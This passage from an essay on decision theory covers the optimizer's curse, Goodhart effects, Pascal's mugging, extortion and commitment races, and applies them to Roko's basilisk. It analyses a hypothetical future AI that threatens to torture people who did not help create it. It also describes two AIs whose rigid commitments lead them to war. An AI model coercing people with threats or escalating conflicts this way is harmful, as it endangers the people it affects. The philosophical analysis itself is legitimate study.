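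The leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of claims that one person can affect a huge number of others, hardly applies to Roko's basilisk. The basilisk threatens each person with her own punishment, so the threat doesn't depend on her having unusual influence over anyone else. The penalty would matter if the storyteller multiplied the victims, for example by threatening that 10³⁰ simulated people would be tortured because of her. He could avoid the penalty by making one person's torture last longer instead.

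Stochastic dominance gives the oddest result, because it can let a selfish person ignore a 1-in-500 risk of torture by the basilisk but require an impartial person to comply. Suppose a person cares only about her own life, and her uncertainty about how well it will go spans the equivalent of 50 happy years. Complying would lose her the equivalent of five. At some levels of lifetime welfare, that loss lowers her chance of reaching the level by about 1 in 20, while avoiding the torture can't raise it by more than 1 in 500. So she may refuse, however terrible the torture. If she instead cares impartially about the total value in the universe, her uncertainty is vastly wider, and she must comply whenever that clearly has the higher expected value and the punishment is small on a cosmic scale. To justify refusing then, she has to argue that 1 in 500 is too high.

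## Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

We can have good reason to think an estimate is too high even when nobody has found a mistake in it. If a donor picks the project with the highest estimated value out of a hundred, she favours projects that are good, but she also favours projects whose value somebody has overestimated. She should therefore expect the winner to be worse than its estimate. This is an objection to the estimates rather than to the rule of maximizing expected value.

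### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Of the four Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, some matter more than others for speculative estimates.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for noise that pushes it up. A more accurate measure reduces the problem, but every imperfect measure has it. The same problem affects any estimate that people act on because the estimate is high.

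An extremal effect occurs when the highest values of a proxy occur in conditions unlike those in which people learned to trust it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their design allows. This is a serious problem for speculative estimates, because what we know about the effects of donations comes from projects on an ordinary scale, while the donor's long shot extends the same reasoning to 10¹⁸ lives. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes John D. Cook on a similar mistake in medicine. If a drug's effect rises in proportion to the dose between 10 and 100 milligrams, no sensible person would expect this to continue up to a kilogram.

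In a causal effect, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. For example, building many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind. This seems a lesser worry here, because choosing a project for its high estimate doesn't usually change what the project can achieve. However, if every donor chooses the same project, it may run out of good uses for the money.

An adversarial effect requires another agent with different aims. In colonial India, people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Someone who invents enormous stakes to get a donation exploits the donor's proxy in the same way. But the regressional and extremal effects can mislead the donor even if everyone is honest.

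### The optimizer's curse

When someone chooses among options, the one with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate. Decision analysts call this form of the regressional effect the optimizer's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler described it formally in 2006.

Suppose three projects all have a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each one separately, and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This means that about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Each estimate is unbiased, so it is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average, the highest estimate is

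3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

Anyone who picks that project expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Luke Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that such disappointments don't cancel out over many decisions, even though the estimates are unbiased.

The size of the disappointment depends on how many projects there are and how rough the estimates are. If every project is really worth 0, the highest estimate is on average:

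| Number of projects | Errors with a standard deviation of 1 | Errors with a standard deviation of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 |

Considering more projects increases the overestimate, but only slowly. The overestimate also grows in direct proportion to the typical error in the estimates, so it is a bigger problem for speculative scenarios, where estimates are rougher.

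The curse also makes people more likely to choose the options they know least about. Suppose the donor has a well-studied project that she knows is worth 1, and a speculative one that is really worth 0 but whose estimate has an error (here and below, a standard deviation) of 10. The speculative project will look better 46 per cent of the time. With ten such speculative projects, at least one will look better 99.8 per cent of the time, so she will almost always pass over the only project that does any good. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 15.

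### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate toward the prior, by more when the estimate is noisier. The prior here is a whole distribution, so it includes how much the donor expected the value of such projects to vary. If the prior and the error are both normal, then

adjusted estimate = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × S² / (S² + E²)

where S is the standard deviation of the prior and E is the standard deviation of the error. With a prior mean of 0 and an S of 1, this is just the estimate divided by 1 + E².

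Suppose one project has an estimate of 100 with an error of 10, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. The first estimate shrinks to 100/101, or about 1, and the second to 2/1.25, or 1.6. The second project is therefore the better choice, even though the first project's original estimate was 50 times as high.

If the prior and the assumed errors are right, choosing by adjusted estimates removes the curse. Each adjusted estimate is the average true value of projects with original estimates like that project's, so we have no reason to expect the project with the highest adjusted estimate to disappoint. In the example of the three worthless projects, the true values do not vary, so S is 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0.

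Shrinkage doesn't always change the decision. If all the projects have the same prior and the same error, every estimate moves toward the prior mean by the same proportion. Estimates of 10, 6 and 4 might become 5, 3 and 2, and the first project would still be the best. The donor would have chosen correctly, though she would be disappointed by how much good the project did. Her choice can change if she compares that project with an option she knows much more about, such as the sure rescue, or with the project's cost.

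### Karnofsky's argument

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky used this to argue against speculative giving. He was replying to people who estimate a donation's value from a formula full of guesses. They admit the result is extremely rough but say it is as likely to be too low as too high, so they treat it as the expected value.

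Karnofsky thinks most people already know not to simply pick the restaurant with the highest average rating. One with 200 online reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with 3 reviews averaging 5. He cites a beer-rating site that in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66. The same formula would give the restaurant with 3 reviews a 3.97 and the one with 200 a 4.70.

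Ignoring the quality of estimates can have stranger consequences. Suppose someone is certain to save a drowning child if she ruins a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that donating the same $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If she took the guess literally, she would let the child drown. She would also have little reason to check the guess. Karnofsky imagines people trying to control the weather because the estimated benefits are enormous. If they ranked every use of their money by such estimates, they could hardly justify spending any of it to find out whether their efforts had any effect.

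His most striking result is about Pascal's mugging. Suppose life experience gives a person a prior for the value of her actions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger's demand comes with an estimated value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error is also X. The adjusted value is then

X / (X² + 1)

The adjusted value of the mugger's offer is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. Once X exceeds 1, the more the mugger promises or threatens, the less his demand is worth attending to. Someone who instead decides that the mugger's story is 99.99 per cent likely to be false, and worth X otherwise, values it at 0.0001X. That value grows without limit as X grows, even though the discount looks cautious. Karnofsky thinks discounts of this sort are usually far too small.

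A large estimate needs less downward adjustment when more evidence supports it. If 100 independent lines of reasoning each gave an estimate of 10 with an error of 10, their average would have an error of only 1, and the adjusted value would be 5 rather than 0.1. Karnofsky therefore gives much more weight to conclusions that several unrelated arguments support.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with much of this in the comments below the GiveWell post. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, he wrote, we should expect a lower score on the next one, because the population average is 100. But he thought Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate it. Karnofsky's argument concerns the second. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post, replied that the practical point was still fundamental. Maximizing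 expected value might be the right goal, but explicit calculations could be a poor way to reach it, just as nobody can explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

### How likely are enormous values?

Ord also said that the right prior in the mugger's case is neither normal nor log-normal. The choice of prior matters because a normal prior practically rules out enormous values in advance. If its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the probability of a value above 100 is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. A heavy-tailed prior, in which the probability of extreme values falls much more gradually, can have the same mean and standard deviation and still make such a value a realistic possibility.

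For example, suppose the prior probability density of a value v is proportional to 1/(1 + v²)². This also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but it gives a value above 100 a probability of about 1 in 5 million. The two priors lead to these adjusted estimates:

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 96 |
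| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The choice of prior hardly matters for the modest estimate, but it largely determines what to conclude from an estimate of 100 with an error of 10. Under the normal prior, a true value near 100 is so improbable that a very large error is the better explanation. Such a value is still unusual under the heavy-tailed prior, but far less unusual than an error ten times the normal size.

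The last row supports Karnofsky. When an estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, the estimate is weak evidence, so it gets little weight under this heavy-tailed prior too. His argument against the mugger therefore works without a normal prior, as long as extreme values are rare enough. If the prior's tail is sufficiently heavy, the adjusted value can keep growing as the mugger raises X.

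The post says that the analysis also works for log-normal distributions, in which values differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, if one applies it to logarithms. But this shrinks large estimates too much. Suppose the median project is worth 1, and both true values and errors typically vary by a factor of ten. An estimate of 100 then shrinks halfway to the median on the logarithmic scale, to 10. That is the median of the adjusted distribution, but the expected value is about 38, because the project might be worth hundreds or thousands.

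Normally distributed errors may also be the wrong model for a speculative argument, which often either works or fails completely. Suppose the project is worth X if the reasoning behind it is sound and nothing otherwise, and the probability that the reasoning is sound is p. The adjusted value is then pX. Karnofsky distrusts this sort of discount, but it is reasonable if p stays the same as X rises. His result requires p to fall faster than 1/X. Pascal needs much the same condition to hold to be safe from the mugger in Bostrom's thought experiment.

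It seems reasonable for p to fall this quickly when the only evidence for X is that someone said it. It is less reasonable for the probability of an asteroid strike to fall this way, because astronomers' evidence doesn't get weaker when someone points out how many future people an impact would prevent from existing. But the estimated number of future people may still be badly wrong, so it needs its own discount.

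### Where the prior comes from

The result depends heavily on the prior, so the donor needs a way to choose one. The beer site can naturally use the average of all its beers, but Karnofsky admits that charity has nothing similar. It isn't clear whether a donor should compare a charity that treats parasitic worms with other such charities, with all health charities, or with every way of trying to do good, and nobody has the averages for any of these groups.

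Another commenter on the GiveWell post, David Barry, showed how much the spread of costs matters. He started from an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, could save a life for $100, and assumed that this figure described the best 5 per cent of them. If the costs of the middle 95 per cent differed by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity would need about $4,500 to save a life, compared with about $260 if they differed by a factor of only 10.

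Karnofsky's answer is to rely on intuition. He thinks his brain draws on many comparisons at once to arrive at a prior, and that writing down only the parts he can justify might make it less accurate. In Coverage Critic's essay, Chris Smith replies that this isn't really a Bayesian method. A prior doesn't have to be well justified to go into the formula, he argues, so anyone who had one could draw it and do the calculation. He calls the Bayesian remedy a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for a seemingly simple solution that turns out to be a harder problem than the original. The remedy works well for an organization that has made many estimates and later measured the results. Most of these philanthropic decisions have no such record, and some concern things that have never happened.

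The essay compares such priors to an atheist's estimate of the probability that God exists. One atheist might say 10 per cent, another 1 per cent and another 0.001 per cent, and none could explain why the figure wasn't ten times higher or lower. Chris Smith has the same trouble estimating the chance that someone will invent whole-brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer) within his lifetime. He first guesses 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100 on second thought, then 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

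The usual reply is that people have to act anyway, and that acting commits them to some probability. The essay quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute making this argument. But a person can turn down a project because she doesn't understand it well enough, without settling on a number. If she cannot say roughly how far an estimate should shrink, though, she cannot claim that shrinkage makes the project worse than the sure rescue, so Chris Smith's objection weakens the sceptic's calculation as much as the enthusiast's.

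A donor may also shrink an estimate that an analyst has already shrunk. An analyst who lowers a figure because it seems too good to be true has applied a prior. A donor who then treats that figure as raw evidence and applies a similar prior counts the same reason for doubt twice.

### When extreme errors are more common than extreme values

Shrinkage normally reduces how much a higher estimate counts in an option's favor without making it count against the option, but a higher estimate can also indicate a worse option. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure M that equals a goal G plus an error. The error is independent of the goal in most of their results. They ask whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among only the options with the highest values of M.

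The effect of stricter selection depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error. If both are normal, the correlation between the estimate and the goal goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but so slowly that it hardly matters. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, stricter selection eventually stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call both cases weak versions of Goodhart's law.

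In the strong version, the correlation between an option's score, M, and its true value becomes negative. This happens when the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law. Suppose errors above any high threshold average 1.5 times that threshold, and an option needs an M of at least 100 to make the shortlist. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 100, so those that qualify have an average M of 150. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 99, so those that qualify have an average error of 148.5 and an average M of 149.5, slightly lower than the average for the worse options.

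A high overall correlation gives little protection. In the bounded case, even if M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all options, selecting fewer than about the top 14 per cent can produce worse results than selecting less strictly. As selection becomes extreme, the average true value falls back to what random choice would give, but not below it.

When the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If the goal's tail is heavier, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the very top. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the measure's correlation with the goal becomes negative. The disagreement about Karnofsky's prior is very similar. Someone who thinks a few projects really are millions of times better than the rest has some reason to trust the highest estimates, while someone who thinks million-fold mistakes are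 more common than million-fold differences in value should distrust them.

The second view seems more plausible for speculative scenarios, because people build these estimates by multiplying several guesses, each of which may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The independence assumption also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit. Something like this could happen if harmful projects were also the hardest to evaluate, though nobody has shown that they are.

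### What an estimate leaves out

An estimate can also mislead without random error if it omits something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on many features of the world, and a proxy for it includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and the proxy rises with every feature it includes. If people maximize the proxy, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because shifting resources from omitted features to included ones always raises the proxy.

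In Neth's example, the true value of the world is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximizes it ends up with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a slight gain if it began with 2.

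So maximizing a proxy is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for when it is, but Neth objects that it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, and that it doesn't guarantee that things get worse than they are now. Neth offers two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if every best attainable world has more than the minimum of some omitted feature. Maximizing the proxy then fails to reach the best world.
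- **Actual Balance** holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every attainable world with only the minimum of it is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

Neth applies the argument to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. A movement that counted only future lives, for instance, would eventually sacrifice everything else, including the welfare of people alive now.

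The result concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the harm begins. Neth also mostly sets uncertainty aside, though an appendix shows that the features can represent expected values. One donor who funds one long shot is far from the limit the theorem describes, though a government or a large movement might come closer.

Neth's most practical remedy is to stop when things start getting worse. This is much harder with speculative scenarios, because a donor who funds work on the far future will not live to see whether it went wrong.

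### Lower, but not zero

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Russell (2022) considers whether any of this defeats a speculative scenario or only reduces its estimated value. Pascal expects to meet more muggers and plans ahead for his own mistakes. Half of the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal cannot tell which is which and guesses at random. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and then offers enough happy days to make the deal look worth 1.5 times Pascal's wallet.

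Whether Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, the real chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, the average of the two. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is worth only 0.75 wallets, and he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days, so the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. He should therefore turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest, which Pascal admits is bizarre.

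The offer from Bostrom's mugger seems worth 100 wallets. Correcting for the tendency of high estimates to be too high roughly halves that value, so Pascal should still hand over his wallet. Larger errors in the estimate would justify a larger discount, but Russell's Pascal finds that the discount is always finite, so a generous enough offer overcomes it.

Karnofsky reaches the opposite conclusion because he corrects the estimated value of paying the mugger, and assumes that the error in this estimate grows at the same rate as the offer. Russell's Pascal instead corrects the probability that the mugger is honest, by an amount that does not depend on the offer. The objection defeats a mugging only if larger claims become less credible at least as fast as they grow. Otherwise it lowers the estimate but does not solve the problem of tiny probabilities.

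It can still settle particular choices. Suppose the donor thinks the money would typically do about as much good as saving one life, so her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one life. She estimates that her long shot would save 1,000 lives. With a normal prior, the long shot beats the sure rescue only if the error in that estimate is below about 32 lives. With the heavy-tailed prior used above, the limit is about 180 lives. Her estimate is nowhere near that accurate, because it depends on a probability that she cannot distinguish from one 10,000 times smaller. She should choose the rescue unless she has reason to think that enormous values are much more common than either prior implies.

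None of these writers applies the argument to Roko's basilisk, but it has some force there. People discuss the basilisk rather than other imaginable future agents partly because it is so frightening, so they have in effect selected it for a high estimate. If the estimated benefit of complying is as uncertain as it is large, Karnofsky's formula implies that making the torture worse lowers the adjusted benefit, which soon becomes too small to justify giving up all one's disposable income. But this assumes a prior centred on zero, meaning that before anyone told the story, complying was as likely to do harm as good. Someone who lowers only Roko's probability of 1 in 500, as Russell's Pascal would, can still find that a sufficiently terrible punishment outweighs the reduction.

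## Threats and claims made because they work

The donor's estimates could mislead her even if everyone were honest, and some people won't be. If she gives her money to whoever names the largest stakes, anyone who wants it has a reason to name larger ones. This is an adversarial Goodhart effect. Threats raise a similar problem, because it makes sense to threaten only people who might give in. In both cases, how she responds to such messages affects which ones she receives.

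### What a number is worth when anyone can say it

Suppose the donor gets 1,000 appeals, of which 100 are honest. Ninety of the honest appeals are for projects that would each save 100 lives, and ten are for projects that would each save 10,000. The other 900 appeals are fraudulent and would save nobody. At first the fraudsters imitate the honest appeals, so nine in ten of them claim 100 lives and the rest claim 10,000. The donor notices that the larger claims are true as often as the smaller ones and starts to favour them. The fraudsters notice the donor's preference and all switch to claiming 10,000.

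| | Appeals claiming 100 lives | Appeals claiming 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the frauds switch | 10% true, worth 10 lives | 10% true, worth 1,000 lives |
| After the frauds switch | 100% true, worth 100 lives | 1.1% true, worth 110 lives |

The honest projects have not changed, but an appeal claiming to save 10,000 lives has lost almost nine-tenths of its expected value. If more than 90 new frauds appear, the modest appeals become the better choice.

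Bayes' rule gives the general result. When a stranger says that N lives are at stake,

odds that the claim is true = P(he is honest and says N) / P(he is lying and says N)

A liar can say 10¹² as easily as 10⁶. If he is equally likely to say either, the larger claim is more credible only if the donor already thought stakes of that size were more common than the smaller ones, and she probably thought they were much rarer. If liars prefer large numbers because large numbers get results, hearing one is a reason to suspect a lie.

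Even a mugger with real powers would exaggerate. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that someone who could destroy a vast population more easily than he could earn $5 might as well overstate the number of victims by a factor of 10 or 100 and ask for $10. The commenter argued that the number becomes irrelevant once it is too large for the listener to check or even imagine.

A number is informative to the extent that it is harder to state when it is false. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike has to give an orbit that other astronomers can check, and she will damage her career if she made it up. The mugger can make his number larger by adding another arrow to the notation, and he risks nothing by doing so.

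### A weak link may be enough

Another commenter replied that the mugger's number doesn't need to be good evidence. Suppose the chance that he is telling the truth is 1/√N, where N is the number of lives he claims are at stake. He becomes less credible as N grows, but he still gains by naming a larger number. If he says 10¹², the chance is one in a million, and the expected number of lives at stake is a million. If he says 10³⁰, the chance falls to one in 10¹⁵, but the expected number of lives rises to 10¹⁵.

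Someone who claims that N lives are at stake can't gain by raising N if his credibility falls at least as fast as 1/N, but the incentive to lie doesn't guarantee that it will. Liars make a number less credible by using it, but they can't all use every number. Whether a claim of 10³⁰ is worth less than a claim of 10¹² depends on whether honest speakers become rare faster than liars do as the numbers grow, and nobody has data on that. The objection that people make such claims because they work is strong in ordinary charity, where no project can save more than a few billion people, but if value has no upper limit, the objection only lowers the estimate of what a claim is worth.

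Paying one mugger can also attract others. The commenter who raised the point about exaggeration said that anyone could control a person who took such threats seriously, and that once word got around, no acceptable outcomes would be left. Paying one mugger therefore costs five dollars for him and five for everyone who hears about it. That total is still finite, so a large enough claim can outweigh it. But the victim's money is finite too. If she always wants it to go where the stated stakes are highest, she has a reason not to pay this mugger, because the next one may name a larger number.

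### When a threat is worth making

A mugger who threatens people also may not want to carry out his threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, treats a threat as a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish her or accept her answer. Punishing her usually leaves him worse off, so the threat is implausible from the start. Ellsberg lists four ways to make it more plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or seem irrational, which Ellsberg says Hitler did by being irrational.

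Suppose the threatener has succeeded, and will certainly punish a refusal. He gains g if the victim gives in, which has probability q, and pays c to punish her if she doesn't. Threatening her is worthwhile only if

q × g > (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q > c / (g + c)

If g is 100 and c is 10, q must be above 10/110, or about 9 per cent. This is the earlier condition for the basilisk's punishment with r set to zero, because nobody pays a mugger who hasn't threatened them.

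Someone known to refuse every threat has a q of zero, so threatening her can only lose the threatener money. Her policy deters threats only if others know it or can predict it. If she has secretly decided to refuse, she will get as many threats as anyone else. She also has to follow the policy reliably when punishment is cheap. If c is 0.01 instead of 10, a threat is worth making even if she gives in only once in 9,000 times.

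Refusing is expensive if the threat comes anyway. Say that giving in costs her 100 and the punishment costs her 300. Once a determined threatener has made his demand, she would lose less by giving in. But if people know that she gives in, everyone who can threaten her will do so, and she will lose 100 each time. If they know that she refuses, the only threats will come from people who ignore her policy. When these make up a share s of all potential threateners, she loses an average of 300s per potential threatener, so refusing is the better policy if s is below a third. In general, it is better if

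s < cost of giving in / cost of the punishment

A harsher punishment makes a policy of refusing to give in to threats harder to justify, even though it gives the threatener no more reason to ignore the policy. If the punishment is a million times as bad as giving in, the policy is worthwhile only if fewer than one potential threatener in a million would ignore it.

### Splitting ten dollars

A person can compromise between always giving in and never giving in. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes one such compromise for a well-known bargaining experiment. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything.

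According to causal decision theory, the responder should accept even $1, since that is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this will offer her $1. But if he can predict that she will reject anything below $9, the same theory implies that he should offer $9, and each player would benefit from being the stubborn one.

Yudkowsky suggests that a responder who considers $5 fair should always accept $5 or more, and should accept less with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off than if he had been fair. If he demands $6 for himself, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He then gets just under $5 on average ($6 × 5/6), so he gains nothing by asking for the extra dollar. She gets about $3.33 on average, compared with nothing if she rejected every unfair offer. The table compares this rule with how often people accepted such offers in one of the studies Yudkowsky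 cites.

| Proposer demands | Acceptance under the rule | Acceptance in the study | Proposer's average in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | just under 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | just under 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | just under 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | just under 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish greed more than the rule requires. They are also much more willing to accept $2 if they know the experimenter did not allow the proposer to offer more, so they seem to be responding to the proposer's choice and not just the amount.

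Yudkowsky thinks this harshness may be sensible when some responders are too soft. Suppose most responders have a 70 per cent chance of accepting $3, so a proposer who demands $7 gets $4.90 on average. If more than 1 in 14 responders have a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, his average rises above the $5 he would get from an even split, and he should demand $7 from everyone. The other responders then get a worse offer because a few give in too easily.

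Unlike flat refusal, the rule lets players who honestly disagree about what is fair still make a deal. If one player thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is, flat refusal leaves both with nothing, while under the rule they nearly always make a deal. Some waste remains, since a demand for $6 leads to no deal about one time in six. Yudkowsky proposed the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution could avoid all waste and also give people no incentive to lie about what they want. Nobody had derived the rule from a formal decision theory when Yudkowsky described it.

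*Probabilistic Negotiation* reports an attempt to use the idea at work. Before a performance review, its author, who ran a risk analysis team, told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, stay with 90 per cent probability if he got an average one, and stay with 50 per cent probability if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. A commenter warned that in most other workplaces this would permanently damage people's trust in him. Another objected that a proposer who is too optimistic about his luck may make a greedy offer that a firm minimum would have deterred.

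The same reasoning works for threats. A threatener's fair share is nothing, so the victim should give in rarely enough that, on average, threatening her leaves him slightly worse off than leaving her alone. In the example where g is 100 and c is 10, she could give in just under 9 per cent of the time. She needs to know what he stands to gain and lose to work out this rate. If she has no idea, refusing every time is safer.

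### Threateners who do not respond

All of this assumes that the threatener's behavior depends on the target's policy. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) asks why the target should be confident of that. The target refuses to let the threatener's demands influence her policy, because otherwise he could exploit her. But he can reason the same way and resolve to make his demand whatever her policy is, expecting most people to give in. DiGiovanni argues that committing to a fair demand solves the problem only if nearly everyone makes that commitment or the other side adapts to it.

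*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen when both sides think like this. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. But if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10, a crash −100, and both swerving 0. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability s, driving straight on is worth 10s − 100(1 − s) and swerving is worth −10(1 − s), so she should drive on if s is above 0.9. Two drivers who are each 95 per cent sure the other will swerve will therefore both throw out their wheels and crash.

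An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, largely regardless of which commitment came first in time. Agents therefore have an incentive to commit before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. Years later they meet, each sees the other's demand as unreasonable, and they go to war.

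More intelligent agents might avoid this problem. Yudkowsky has argued that an agent using updateless decision theory need not fear learning about others' commitments, because it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) replies that the earlier self still has to decide how far other agents' demands should influence it, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. Greater intelligence makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining may be more like playing the copy, since cleverer agents find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat.

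The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes one possible remedy, in which AIs bargain through programs that can read each other and make commitments that depend on what they find. The AIs would not have to choose between making a rigid demand and giving in to whoever committed first. The problem still seems unsolved. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the solution might stop small disagreements from becoming disasters.

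A refusal policy can still be useful. A threatener can always get a payoff of zero by leaving people alone, so it makes sense for him to commit to a threat only if he has some confidence that they will give in. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but thinks other people are too sure of this.

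A threatener that can't respond to incentives may have been built by someone who can. Yudkowsky considers a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9. If someone built it that way to get $9, the proposer should offer $9 no more than 55 per cent of the time, so that building such robots doesn't pay. But it would be silly to refuse a field's grain because the amount is "unfair", since nobody designed the field to exploit farmers and refusing the grain won't make it yield more.

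### Telling a threat from a trade

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky recommended in his first reply to Roko accepting every beneficial acausal trade and ignoring all attempts at acausal blackmail. A person can follow this advice only if they can tell the two apart.

Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* identifies extortion by comparing each outcome with the default, meaning what would have happened without the threat. In extortion, the extorter does best if the victim surrenders, but carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than either the default or backing down would. The victim ends up worse off than under the default whether she surrenders or he carries out the threat. A seller who walks away from a deal leaves the buyer where she started, so his refusal to lower the price isn't extortion.

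Agreeing on the default is difficult. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was countries being free to put missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Armstrong also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. This is plainly blackmail if he followed them around, but if they happened to walk into a picture of something else, he could say he is charging a reasonable fee for keeping it private. Fairness doesn't settle what counts as extortion either, because someone can use extortion to obtain fair treatment.

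A useful test is whether the target would have been better off if the other person had known in advance that she would refuse. A photographer who hunts for affairs would have left a couple alone if he had known they wouldn't pay for the picture. But if he had photographed them by accident, he would have the picture anyway, and they might have wanted the chance to buy it.

The post *Extortion and Pascal's wager* applies the distinction to religion. It suggests that if God's decisions depend on how people respond to threats, people should respond to a god who offers heaven but ignore one who threatens them with hell. This works only if hell is a threat. If damnation simply happens to unbelievers, as drowning happens to people who can't swim, ignoring it achieves nothing.

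### Can people commit themselves?

People are bad at making binding commitments. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't really commit to this. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow updateless decision theory, and is now glad that binding himself to it was impossible.

This weakness protects people from some foolish commitments but also makes their refusals less reliable. Someone may sincerely say that she would never pay a kidnapper and then pay when he takes her child. A threatener who could predict her behavior would base his decision on what she would do, not on what she had resolved to do. Her policy would work against him only if she really would refuse, which is harder than resolving to refuse.

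### What this implies about the basilisk

The point about inflated claims hardly applies to Roko himself, who wasn't using the story to raise money, but the threat game is more useful. Suppose an AI would gain a million times as much from one person's compliance as it would lose by punishing one refusal. If it had to adopt a single policy for everyone who had heard the argument, the threat would be worthwhile as long as more than about one in a million of them gave in because of it. One person's refusal would hardly affect that decision. She would be like a firm ultimatum-game responder whose neighbours are too soft. Her refusal would protect her only if the AI considered each person separately and could predict what she would do.

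The argument for refusing is that people should not reward the AI's threat even if it is real. This depends on whether the AI responds to people's policies and whether people can keep to them. Yudkowsky's argument that no human knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it depends on neither. If he is right, someone who worries that she would give in has no more to fear than someone who is sure she wouldn't.

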